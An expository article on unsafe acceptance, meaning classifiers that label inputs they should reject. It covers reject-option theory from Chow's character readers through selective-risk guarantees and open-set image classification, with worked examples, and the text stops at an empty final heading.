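# Unsafe acceptance: why accuracy does not show whether a classifier admits inputs it should reject

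## What unsafe acceptance is and how accuracy hides it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a scan or a sentence, one label from a fixed list. Its developers usually judge it by accuracy, the share of test inputs it labels correctly. Accuracy can fail to reveal unsafe acceptance, which occurs when a system accepts an input it should have rejected and acts on it. The input might be a scan too blurred to read or a photograph of something that is not on the list. Any label is a failure in these cases, because the system should not have given one.

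Capable systems fail this way too. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave language models problems about steel beams under load. Half of the loads were beyond the point at which the beam collapses, so one of the requested quantities did not exist. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 20 possible problems but rejected none of the 20 impossible ones. A test with only the possible problems would have shown 95% accuracy and missed this failure.

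"Unsafe acceptance" is not a standard term. Other fields use the terms "false acceptance", "undetected failure" or "residual error", and the differences between them are easier to see in a numerical example.

### Scores, thresholds and the option to reject

Most classifiers compute a number for every label on the list and output the label with the highest number. In a neural network, the last step is usually the softmax function, which turns the raw outputs v₁, v₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one. The number for label i is exp(vᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(v) over all labels. The largest of these numbers commonly serves as the confidence score.

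Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a car shown to a classifier that tells types of pet apart. The softmax scores for the pets add up to one, with nothing left over for "none of these". If the only labels are "cat" and "dog", and the car produces raw outputs of 1 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", the softmax score for "dog" is about 0.95. The scores depend only on the gap between the two outputs, so a picture that resembles neither animal can still get a high score.

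A reject option lets the system give no answer and pass the input to a person or a safe fallback. The simplest version is a threshold t. The system accepts an input if its confidence score is at least t and rejects it otherwise. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) treats rejection as one more label and notes that a high threshold makes the model reject more inputs. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Selective prediction is the combination of a model and a rule for which inputs it answers. The operating point is the threshold in use, together with the error rates it produces.

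The rule need not rely on the classifier's own confidence. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejectors that use the classifier's output from separate filters that compare each input with the training data before it reaches the classifier. This choice limits which inputs a system can reject. Many classifiers learn only the boundary between labels. They can flag an input close to that boundary, but they can't detect that an input is new because they don't learn how common similar inputs were in training.

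### Three grounds for turning an input away

An input is admissible if judging it is part of the system's job and a correct answer exists. A system may still be right to reject an admissible input because the model will probably get it wrong. For example, a photograph of a cat at dusk has a correct label, which a better model might find. A confidence score addresses this risk of error more directly than it addresses other reasons for rejection.

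Other inputs, such as the car, have no right answer among those available. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for language models, includes a question from a dog's owner who has a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Sometimes one of the available answers is true, but the evidence doesn't show which. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated videos of paired lipid vesicles, tiny membrane bubbles that may or may not be joined by a microscopic neck. One of the two labels is always true, but in some videos the neck is too faint or too briefly visible for anyone to know which. The "three-way accuracy" in *CHASE* counts a system as correct on such a video only if it abstains, so a guess that matches the true label earns no credit.

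The remaining reason to reject an input is a rule that forbids admitting it, whatever the model knows. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) place safety and privacy in this category. They call these "human values" and separate them from answerability and the model's confidence. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude refusals on policy or safety grounds from their tests because they want to measure reasoning about uncertainty.

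A single score does not cover every reason to reject an input. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that receive both hard inputs and out-of-distribution ones, which come from a source unlike the training data. Both call for abstention, "but for subtly different reasons". The paper proves that the best rule may reject an input even when the classifier gives its top label a probability close to one, if the input is much more likely to have come from the out-of-distribution source.

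Test makers do not always separate the grounds for rejecting an input. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that AbstentionBench sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so it has no separate category for a mathematics problem that has an answer the model cannot reach. The choice of labels can also change which inputs are admissible. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) sort doctors' notes into six categories, including "Unknown" for notes with too little evidence, so a vague note has a right answer and is admissible.

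### Five outcomes and four measures

An input has one of five outcomes, depending on whether it is admissible and what the system does with it. Each letter stands for the number of inputs with that outcome.

| Outcome | Input | Response | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | admissible | right answer | C |
| Accepted error | admissible | wrong answer | W |
| False rejection | admissible | none, though the system could have answered correctly | F |
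| Rightly rejected | inadmissible | none | R |
| Unsafe acceptance | inadmissible | any answer | U |

Wen and colleagues use a similar table, but its rows do not clearly cover an admissible input that the system rejects and would have got wrong. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) counts this rejection as a success, whereas Wen and colleagues count every abstention on an answerable question as excessive caution. A tester must record the withheld answers to distinguish rejections that prevented an error from those that withheld a right answer. The scheme that Condessa and colleagues use has four cells (right or wrong, accepted or rejected) and none for inputs without a right answer, so it counts an unsafe acceptance as an ordinary error.

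With N inputs in all, the measures are these:

- Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system accepts: (C + W + U) / N.
- Selective risk is the share of accepted inputs on which the answer is wrong. On admissible inputs that is W / (C + W).
- The unsafe acceptance rate is the share of inadmissible inputs that the system accepts: U / (U + R).
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

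Selective risk can be defined in more than one way once the test includes inadmissible inputs. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, compute it only on accepted inputs from the familiar source, so the formula remains W / (C + W). Xia and Bouganis average over all accepted inputs and weight wrong answers and out-of-distribution inputs separately. The example below uses the first definition, which keeps wrong answers on familiar inputs separate from the acceptance of inadmissible ones.

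AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold. This makes it useful for comparing scores, as in image benchmarks, but an operator cannot learn from it how many bad inputs a system will admit at the threshold in use.

### Ten thousand inputs

Suppose that two systems receive the same 10,000 inputs, 100 of which should be rejected. System A answers all 10,000. System B has a reject option and rejects 95 of the 100, along with 250 admissible inputs that it would have answered correctly.

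| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 9,800 | 9,600 |
| Accepted errors | 100 | 50 |
| False rejections | 0 | 250 |
| Rightly rejected | 0 | 95 |
| Unsafe acceptances | 100 | 5 |
| Accuracy, with proper rejections counted as correct | 98.0% | 96.95% |
| Coverage | 100% | 96.55% |
| Selective risk | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe acceptance rate | 100% | 5% |

A has higher accuracy than B, even though the formula used here, (C + R) / N, counts B's 95 correct rejections. But A admits every input it should have rejected.

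Costs change the ranking. Franc and colleagues assign separate losses to a wrong answer, to rejecting a familiar input, to predicting on a foreign one and to rightly rejecting one. Let a wrong answer cost 5, a false rejection 1, a proper rejection nothing and an unsafe acceptance u. Then:

- A costs 100 × 5 + 100u = 500 + 100u.
- B costs 50 × 5 + 250 × 1 + 5u = 500 + 5u.

The systems' total penalties differ by 95u, all of it from unsafe acceptances. If admitting a bad input is as bad as a wrong answer (u = 5), A's total penalty is 1,000 and B's is 525. If it is twenty times as bad (u = 100), A's is 10,500 and B's is 1,000.

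Franc and colleagues acknowledge that penalties such as u are hard to set because the harms are often measured in different units. As an alternative, they propose minimising selective risk among classifiers that accept at least a given share of familiar inputs and at most a given share of foreign ones. If a designer required a classifier to accept at least 95% of the admissible inputs and at most 10% of the others, B would meet both limits, since it accepts 97.5% and 5%, but A would not qualify.

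### Why accuracy misses the difference

Many test sets contain nothing to reject. On the 9,900 admissible inputs alone, A scores 99.0% and B scores 97.0%, but those results cannot show what A does with the other 100. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that most evaluations of mathematical reasoning in language models have used only answerable problems. Hendrickx and colleagues state that the test data must include examples of whatever kind of input the system is supposed to reject.

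Adding such inputs in realistic proportions helps little, because they are rare. If they make up 1% of the total, a system that admits all of them loses only one percentage point of accuracy. B gives 200 fewer correct answers than A on admissible inputs, which lowers its accuracy by two points, and its 95 proper rejections raise it by less than one. If both systems kept the same error rates while the mix changed, A would stay ahead on accuracy until inadmissible inputs made up about 2.1% of the total. At 10%, with the same error rates, A would score 89.1% and B 96.8%. Xia and Bouganis note that practitioners cannot control the mix in actual use and are likely to know little about it.

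Test makers can include a larger share of inadmissible inputs, but accuracy then depends on the share they chose. In the version of AbstentionBench used in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, 44.7% of the 8,220 prompts are unanswerable, which is presumably far from the share any deployed assistant receives. The unsafe acceptance rate doesn't depend on this share because it is calculated only over inadmissible inputs. It still depends on which inadmissible inputs the tester picked. For example, a pet classifier may reliably reject cars but admit foxes.

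Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. In the example, B has 305 failures and A has 200, but 250 of B's were inputs sent to a person who could still deal with them, while all of A's went through without review. A missed diagnosis on a readable scan, a confident report on an unreadable scan, and sending a readable scan to a radiologist each count as one error.

The unsafe acceptance rate alone would be a poor replacement for accuracy, because a system that rejects everything has a rate of zero. The rate means little without the false rejections or the coverage at the same operating point. A system that rejects everything also rejects all 9,900 admissible inputs. With a penalty of 1 for each, its total penalty is lower than A's only if u exceeds 94, and lower than B's only if u exceeds 1,880. GPT-6-Luna, a model from OpenAI, came close to this behavior in the beam tests, where it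 rejected 19 of the 20 impossible problems but solved only 2 of the 20 possible ones. AbstentionBench and other evaluations therefore pair unanswerable questions with answerable ones, so that indiscriminate abstention lowers the score.

### One system, several error rates

Some authors call every accepted error a false acceptance. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for spotting untrustworthy predictions, defines a Type II error as accepting any input that the classifier would not classify correctly, whether or not it resembles the training data. Ali and colleagues use "unsafe accepted error" for any wrong label that passes their checks without review. On 5,000 held-out notes, those checks raised accuracy from 71.5% when all notes were accepted to 84.4% when 72.3% were accepted, reducing accepted errors from 1,425 to roughly 560. This reduction is useful,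 but none of the errors was an unsafe acceptance as defined in the table above, because every note had a right category.

The figure can depend heavily on the definition. Wen and colleagues give a formula for "unsafe responses" that adds wrong answers on answerable questions to answers on unanswerable ones, then divides by that sum plus the proper abstentions. System B's result under this formula is 55 / 150, or 37%, while its unsafe acceptance rate is 5%.

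"False positive rate" is worse, because it has opposite meanings in two papers from the same year. Franc and colleagues use it for the share of foreign inputs that the system accepts, which is 5% for B. Narasimhan and colleagues use it for the share of familiar inputs that the system wrongly flags as foreign, which would be 2.5% for B (250 rejections out of 9,900). Below, "accepted error" always means a wrong answer on an admissible input, and "unsafe acceptance" always means that the system accepted an input it should have rejected.

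## Character readers and the rule for when to reject

An early theory of the reject option came from office automation. Engineers in the 1950s were building machines to read numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out when such a machine should decline to read a character. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) treated rejection as a decision with its own penalty. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed how many errors each rejection prevents.

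### A price on rejection

A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and the machine sampled the voltage at several moments. With perfect printing and no electrical noise, the samples would match the ideal pattern of one character exactly, but worn print and noise usually prevented an exact match. A machine could reject a character whenever the second-best match came within a set fraction of the best, but that rule was not necessarily the best.

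Chow's character reader uses how common each character is, how likely each character is to produce the observed signal, and a penalty for each outcome. It calculates the expected penalty for every possible label and for rejection, then chooses the option with the lowest expected penalty. Penalties can differ between mistakes because, for instance, reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. Chow expected the penalties for errors to be much larger than those for rejections, since undetected errors were the most serious concern in designing a reader.

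The rule is simpler if all errors cost the same. Let pᵢ be the share of characters that are of type i, and Fᵢ(v) the likelihood that type i produces the signal v. The probability that the character is of type i, given the signal, is pᵢFᵢ(v) divided by the sum of the same product over all types. Call the largest of these probabilities P. If an error costs e, a rejection r and a correct reading c, then:

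- accepting costs Pc + (1 − P)e on average;
- rejecting costs r.

The reader should accept when the first amount is no greater than the second, that is, when P is at least (e − r) / (e − c).

If the penalty is 20 for an error, 1 for a rejection and 0 for a correct reading, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. When a character has a 97% chance of being a 3, accepting it carries an average penalty of 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so the reader accepts. At 90% the average penalty is 2 and the reader rejects, even though it would have been right nine times out of ten. Only the relative penalties matter. If manual inspection became four times as expensive, raising the penalty for a rejection to 4, and the penalty for an error stayed at 20, the threshold would fall to 80%.

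This rule penalizes every rejection equally, whether or not the withheld answer was right, whereas in the example of Systems A and B there was no penalty for a proper rejection.

### How many errors a rejection prevents

By 1970 Chow was at IBM, and the second paper describes sending rejected characters to be rescanned or inspected manually. Without rejection, some of these characters would have been misread, but others would have been read correctly. The error-reject trade-off is the relation between the error rate and the reject rate as the threshold changes.

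One of Chow's examples has two equally common characters whose signals follow bell curves of equal width. If the centres of the curves are four standard deviations apart, the formulas give these results for 10,000 characters:

| Accept only above | Errors | Rejections | Correct readings | Total cost (error 20, rejection 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no threshold | 228 | 0 | 9,772 | 4,560 |
| 95% | 31 | 1,000 | 8,969 | 1,620 |
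| 99% | 8 | 1,966 | 8,026 | 2,126 |

The first 1,000 rejections prevent 197 errors and the next 966 prevent only 23. Chow proved that returns always diminish in this way under the optimal rule. A character exactly at the 95% threshold has a 5% chance of being wrong, so rejecting 100 more like it prevents about 5 errors. Each error counts as 20 times as bad as a rejection, so preventing 5 errors just offsets the 100 rejections, and rejecting characters above the threshold does more harm than good.

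The threshold also keeps the error rate among accepted characters from exceeding 5%, because no accepted character has more than a 5% chance of being misread. In the example, the rate is 31 in 9,000, or about 0.34%, because most accepted characters are far clearer than the borderline ones.

Chow found that this relation can be used to calculate a machine's error rate from its rejections. This is useful because the machine can count its own rejections, while a person has to check its readings to find errors. If each newly rejected character has a known chance of being wrong, an engineer can get the error rate by adding up those chances as the threshold rises. The method depends on the machine's probabilities being right.

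### From a price to a guaranteed risk

Costs like 20 and 1 are often hard to set. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how bad an unnecessary handover is compared with a mistake. The paper builds on *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010), which adopted the name "selective classification" for the reject option and described it as a trade-off between risk and coverage. The 2010 paper analysed the noise-free case, in which a perfect classifier exists. Geifman and El-Yaniv wanted a method for trained neural networks, which make mistakes.

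Their user chooses a target for selective risk and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. The algorithm then needs a trained classifier, a confidence score and a sample of m labelled examples that it can use for calibration:

1. Sort the examples by confidence score.
2. Take the score of the middle example as a trial threshold. Count the examples that score at least that much, and the wrong answers among them.
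3. From those two counts, compute an upper limit on the true selective risk.
4. If the limit is below the target, try a lower threshold, which accepts more inputs. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Keep halving the remaining range, for log₂ m steps rounded up, and output the last threshold together with its limit.

The limit in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. With k errors among n accepted examples, it is the value b that solves

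Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. Any rate above b would make so few errors less likely than δ.

Suppose a classifier makes 5 errors in 500 accepted cases. The observed risk is 1%, but with δ at 0.05 the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 2.1%. A classifier with a true risk of 2.1% would make 5 or fewer errors in about one sample out of 20. An operator with a target of 2% could not use this threshold yet.

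That calculation is for one threshold fixed in advance. The algorithm tries several on the same sample, which makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of steps. With 1,000 calibration examples there are 10 steps, each with a δ of 0.005, and the limit for 5 errors in 500 rises to about 2.8%.

Showing that the risk is below a low limit takes a large sample, even when the classifier makes no mistakes. For a fixed rule with no observed errors, Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, gives the usual approximation of roughly 3/n for the 95% upper limit on the risk, where n is the number of accepted cases. With 500 accepted cases and no errors, the limit is about 0.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 accepted cases without an error.

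Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on standard image collections, using the largest softmax score as the measure of confidence and a δ of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, their network was 93.5% accurate when it classified every picture. With a target risk of 1%, it classified 78.6% of the test pictures and was wrong on 0.92% of those. ImageNet is harder and required more rejections. ResNet-50 met a 2% target at 59% coverage on the "top-5" test, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. When only the best guess counted, coverage at the same target was 26%.

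Better networks have since replaced these, so the coverage figures are out of date. The guarantee held in all 38 results that the paper reports, with the risk on the test pictures staying below the computed limit.

### Three aims, one kind of rule

A designer can set a penalty for each rejection, as Chow did, or a maximum risk, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. A designer can also set a minimum coverage, for example if there are only enough inspectors for a tenth of the cheques. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the same kind of rule is optimal in all three cases.

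| Formulation | The designer fixes | The best rule achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | the cost of a rejection | the lowest expected cost |
| Bounded risk | the highest selective risk allowed | the greatest coverage |
| Bounded coverage | the lowest coverage allowed | the lowest selective risk |

In all three formulations, the system gives the label with the lowest expected loss and accepts the input if that loss is below a threshold. If a rule accepted a risky input while rejecting an equally common safer one, swapping the two would lower the risk and leave coverage unchanged. The best rule therefore accepts inputs from safest to riskiest up to a threshold, and the formulations differ only in how they set it. In the two-character example, a loss of 1 for a rejection and 20 for an error, a risk ceiling of about 0.34%, and a coverage floor of 90% all give a confidence threshold of about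 95%.

When many inputs fall exactly at the threshold, a plain threshold cannot reach every level of coverage. In Chow's example, half of all signals are equally likely to come from either of two characters and the other half are unmistakable. A plain threshold can accept all the ambiguous signals or none of them, so coverage is either 100% or 50%. To reach 75%, the system has to accept half of the ambiguous signals at random. Franc, Prusa and Voracek include this random choice in their general rule.

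The formulations behave differently when conditions change. If printing gets worse, a reader with fixed costs keeps its 95% threshold and rejects more characters. When the operator recalibrates a reader with a coverage floor of 90%, its threshold has to fall, and its error rate rises. A designer mainly worried about errors should therefore be wary of a coverage target, even though the optimal rule has the same form under both formulations.

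### Wrong probabilities and changed inputs

Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are correct. If a reader assigns 96% to characters that it reads correctly only 90% of the time, it accepts them at an expected loss of 2, when rejecting them would have meant a loss of 1. Chow acknowledged in 1957 that the noise is usually hard to estimate realistically. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in the estimated probabilities make Chow's rule suboptimal, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

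Such errors also make error rates calculated from rejections less reliable. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, turned Chow's idea into statistical tests that need no labelled test data. But when they estimated the bell curves from samples, the error rates they calculated from rejections were lower than the true ones.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm is less exposed to this problem because it uses the confidence score only to rank inputs and takes the error rates from the calibration sample. If the ranking is poor, the computed limit is still valid, but it may be far from the risk the user asked for.

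The algorithm assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration sample. Suppose that 90% of the accepted characters in the sample came from new printers, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% from worn ones, with an error rate of 5%. The selective risk is 0.95%. If worn printers later account for half of the accepted characters, the risk rises to 2.75%, even though the classifier, the threshold and the error rate for each type of printer have not changed. The original guarantee does not cover this mix. A new calibration sample would reveal the problem, but only after someone had collected and labelled it.

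### A smudge or a foreign letter

Both methods also assume that every input belongs to one of the known classes. Chow's probabilities add up to one over the characters on the list, just as the softmax scores for the car add up to one over the pet classes.

In a reader for the ten digits, a clean 7 might give a product pᵢFᵢ(v) of 0.099 for "7" and a total of 0.001 for the other nine digits. The probability of "7" is then 0.099 / 0.100, or 99%. A letter from another alphabet fits all ten digits badly and might give 0.000099 for "7" and 0.000001 for the rest. Both numbers are a thousand times smaller, but dividing the first by their sum still gives 99%, so the reader accepts the letter as a 7.

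A character reader correctly rejects a smudged digit that looks halfway between a 3 and an 8, because the probability is split between them. But if a smudge hides the digit completely and looks more like a 1 than like any other digit, the reader may accept it with high confidence. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% removes more of the ambiguous marks but does little to remove marks that slightly resemble one digit and hardly resemble the others.

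If the bell curves in the two-character example are centred at 0 and 4, with a standard deviation of 1, a reader with a 95% threshold rejects signals between about 1.26 and 2.74, where the two characters are hard to tell apart. Yet it accepts a signal of 40, which is 36 standard deviations from the nearer centre. Neither character would plausibly produce that signal, but the reader gives the nearer one a probability of almost 100% because the other is far less likely still to have produced it.

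Chow's proof excludes signals that no character on the list could produce. When the noise follows a bell curve, this exclusion has no effect, because the curve never reaches zero and any character could produce any signal. Chow also described an "error-free" reader for noise with hard limits. It accepts a signal only if exactly one character could have produced it, so by its formula it would also reject a mark that fits no character. The reader would need printing controlled well enough that the possible range of every character was known.

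The calculation already contains the evidence that a mark is strange. The sum in the denominator measures how likely the signal is under all the known characters together, and it is 0.100 for the clean 7 and 0.0001 for the foreign letter. Chow's rule uses this sum only as a divisor. The later extension to unknown classes adds a test of whether the input is likely to have come from outside the known classes.

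These acceptances can also escape the usual monitoring. Suppose that 100 foreign letters reach the two-character reader along with the 10,000 ordinary characters, and that it accepts every foreign letter with near certainty. Bad readings rise from 0.34% of accepted readings to 1.4% (131 of 9,100), but the number of rejections stays at 1,000. Chow's method of calculating errors from rejections would attribute almost no errors to the foreign letters, because the reader assigns almost no probability to its being wrong about them.

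A selective-risk guarantee has the same gap if the calibration sample contains only admissible inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv randomly split each image collection into calibration and test halves, and every picture in both halves belonged to a class the network had learned. Their 38 results therefore don't measure how often the network would accept a picture of something else. Tan states this kind of condition openly in a framework for engineering work, where every guarantee applies only to inputs within a declared valid domain. The guarantees don't establish whether an input falls within that domain.

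Adding a few foreign letters to the calibration sample and counting each acceptance as an error would help little, because rare inputs have as little effect on selective risk as on accuracy. An operator who wants to control unsafe acceptance needs a separate limit for it, and enough inadmissible examples to check that the character reader stays within that limit.

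## Image classifiers shown classes they were never taught

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trained a small neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then showed it 10,032 characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The network gave most of these characters a high softmax score for one of the ten digits. When the score threshold for accepting an input was high enough to reject 99% of the Devanagari characters, the network correctly labelled only 7.8% of the real digits.

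The Devanagari characters belong to unknown classes, which appear in use but which the network never learned. Open-set classification is the task of labelling inputs from known classes and rejecting inputs from unknown ones. Closed-set accuracy is accuracy on the known classes alone.

### How an unfamiliar object gets a high score

A softmax threshold rejects inputs from unknown classes only if the network spreads its probability over many labels for those inputs. Ordinary training does not optimize for this. The boundaries the network learns between digits extend into regions of image space that held no training examples, so a character from an unknown class that falls well inside the region for "3" gets a high score for "3".

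Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) found high-confidence predictions on images that people could not recognise. Narasimhan and colleagues cite that work as evidence that standard classifiers can be confident about arbitrary inputs. Hein and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical reason for this confidence in networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

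As an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, each ReLU eventually stays either on or off, and every raw output then changes at a constant rate. Unless the two leading outputs change at exactly the same rate, the gap between them keeps growing, and the softmax score depends only on such gaps. If the outputs for "dog" and "cat" start level and rise by 1.5 and 1 per step, the score for "dog" is 73% after 2 steps, 99.3% after 10, and 99.995% after 20, even though the picture is by then nothing like a dog.

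The fixed range of pixel values limits how far a real photograph can lie in any direction, but many confident mistakes occur without a large distance. Dhamija and colleagues measured the length of the feature vector, the list of numbers that the last layer receives. It averaged 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari characters. The response to the unfamiliar characters was weaker, but it still favored one class enough to give most of them a high score.

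### Perfect accuracy without a softmax

Classifiers without a softmax step can fail in the same way. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on a label. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (Feng, Desai and colleagues, 2024) tested one on simulated points in a plane, not on images. The forest learned three of seven clusters, and was tested on points held back from those three and all the points from the other four. It labelled 100% of the known points correctly but detected none of the unknown points, and scored 35.01% overall.

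The last result was inevitable because a standard forest has no reject option. The overall score applies only to the test set, in which 35.01% of the points came from the known clusters.

Feng and colleagues then added a distance-based rejector. It compares a new point's average distance to its nearest neighbours in the winning class with its average distance to its nearest neighbours in other classes. The first distance is much smaller when the point is close to a cluster, but the two are nearly equal when it is far from every cluster. The forest with this rejector detected 93.0% of the unknown points, and its accuracy on known points fell to 95.9%. These points came from simulated clusters in a plane, and photographs rarely separate as cleanly.

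### Two rates at every threshold

Dhamija and colleagues proposed the Open-Set Classification Rate curve, or OSCR curve, to show what each threshold gains and costs. For a threshold t, it plots two quantities:

- The correct classification rate is the share of all known inputs for which the right label has the highest score and that score is at least t.
- The unsafe acceptance rate is the share of all unknown inputs for which any label scores at least t. (Dhamija and colleagues call it the false positive rate.)

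Lowering the threshold t either raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. At the lowest threshold, the system accepts every input, so the correct classification rate equals closed-set accuracy and the unsafe acceptance rate is 100%. Closed-set accuracy therefore describes only this end of the curve. In the example of 10,000 inputs, System A operates at this end, with 99.0% correct and 100% of the bad inputs accepted. System B operates at 97.0% correct, with 5% of the bad inputs accepted.

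For the digit network, the points that matter to an operator are at the other end. The table gives the correct classification rate on digits when the network accepts a fixed share of the Devanagari characters.

| Training method | 0.1% accepted | 1% accepted | 10% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 0% | 7.8% | 90.1% |
| Letters as an extra class | 44.0% | 75.3% | 93.1% |
| Entropic Open-Set loss | 87.5% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
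| Objectosphere loss | 91.1% | 96.6% | 97.9% |

The three methods below the first row also train on handwritten Latin letters as examples to reject. The simplest adds an eleventh label for them. The Entropic Open-Set loss trains the network to give all ten digits the same probability for letters. The Objectosphere loss also pushes the feature vector towards zero for letters while keeping it long for digits. If the last layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zero makes every raw output zero, and the softmax then gives each digit a probability of 10%.

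The gains were smaller on photographs. Dhamija and colleagues trained a larger network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and tested it on unseen classes from a related collection. When 1% of the unknown photographs were accepted, the correct classification rate was 23.4% after ordinary training and 43.3% with the best variant of their method.

The OSCR curve does not distinguish known inputs that the system mislabels from those it rejects, because both lower the correct classification rate by the same amount. A rate of 80% could mean that 20% of the known inputs went to a person for review, or that 20% got a wrong label. An operator still needs the selective risk to tell these cases apart.

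### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Many papers on open-set classification report closed-set accuracy together with AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks known inputs above unknown ones. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, "vigorously discourage" the use of AUROC to evaluate open-set classification. AUROC does not measure whether the predicted label is right, so a classifier of dog breeds that ranked every dog above every other object would have an AUROC of 1 even if it got every breed wrong.

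AUROC also averages over all thresholds, most of which a cautious operator would never use. Bisgin and colleagues show the effect with 15 combinations of training and rejection methods on three tests. The tests come from *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022), which divides ImageNet's classes into known and unknown ones at several levels of similarity. In one test, the known classes are 116 kinds of dog and the unknown ones are 166 non-animal classes.

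Two rejection scores on the same dog network give different winners. The first is the largest raw output. The second, OpenMax, compares a photograph's features with the average features of each class and lowers the scores of photographs whose features are unusually far from those averages.

| | Largest raw output | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.954 |
| Correct with 0.1% of unknowns accepted | 21.1% | 36.2% |
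| Correct with 1% accepted | 49.6% | 58.6% |
| Correct with 10% accepted | 67.3% | 67.2% |

The largest raw output has a higher AUROC than OpenMax, but OpenMax is much better for an operator who can tolerate few unsafe acceptances. At an unsafe acceptance rate of 10%, the two perform almost equally.

Sometimes no threshold gives the unsafe acceptance rate an operator wants. In another of the tests, with animals, plants and objects among both the known and the unknown classes, a network with ordinary training and a softmax threshold had an AUROC of 0.80, but its unsafe acceptance rate stayed above 1% at every threshold. Bisgin and colleagues explain that many scores can reach 1 to any reasonable precision, so unknown photographs tie with known ones at the top. Some OSCR curves therefore stop early, which makes the area under the curve hard to compare between methods.

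### Unknowns admitted at a fixed cost in accuracy

An operator may prefer to set the threshold by deciding how many correct answers the system can lose. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for this, F@C95. It is the share of unknown inputs the system accepts when the threshold is set so that the correct classification rate is 95% of closed-set accuracy. For a classifier with 80% closed-set accuracy, this means it still labels 76% of the known photographs correctly at that threshold.

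GHOST itself is a rejection method for networks that have already completed their training. It works in four steps:

1. For each class, collect the feature vectors of the training photographs that the network labels correctly, and record the mean and standard deviation of every feature.
2. When a new photograph arrives, find the label with the largest raw output.
3. Measure how many standard deviations each feature lies from that class's mean, and add up the results.
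4. Divide the raw output by that sum, and reject the photograph if the quotient is below the threshold.

If two photographs have the same raw output but one deviates twice as much from its class, that one's score is half as high. In one of the paper's examples, a network mistakes another kind of shark for a hammerhead. The photograph's features deviate much more from the hammerhead means than a real hammerhead's do, so GHOST lowers its score.

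Rabinowitz and colleagues tested a large network trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The table shows the share of unknown photographs it accepted at the F@C95 threshold.

| Source of unknown photographs | GHOST | Softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Other ImageNet classes, easier set | 48% | 53% |
| Other ImageNet classes, harder set | 53% | 64% |
| NINCO, selected to exclude any of the 1,000 classes | 35% | 51% |
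| OpenImage-O, from a public image database | 17% | 39% |

GHOST was better in every row, but it still admitted between a sixth and a half of unknown objects, which is unsafe for many uses.

Rejection also reduces correct classification more for some known classes than for others. With thresholds that admitted 10% of the unknowns, Rabinowitz and colleagues found that correct classification varied about 1.7 to 2.2 times as much between classes under a softmax threshold as under GHOST. A system can therefore keep most of its overall accuracy while rejecting much of one difficult class. GHOST depends on features that roughly follow a bell curve within each class, and it performed worse on DenseNet-121, an older network in which more features failed a statistical test for that shape.

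### The case for accuracy

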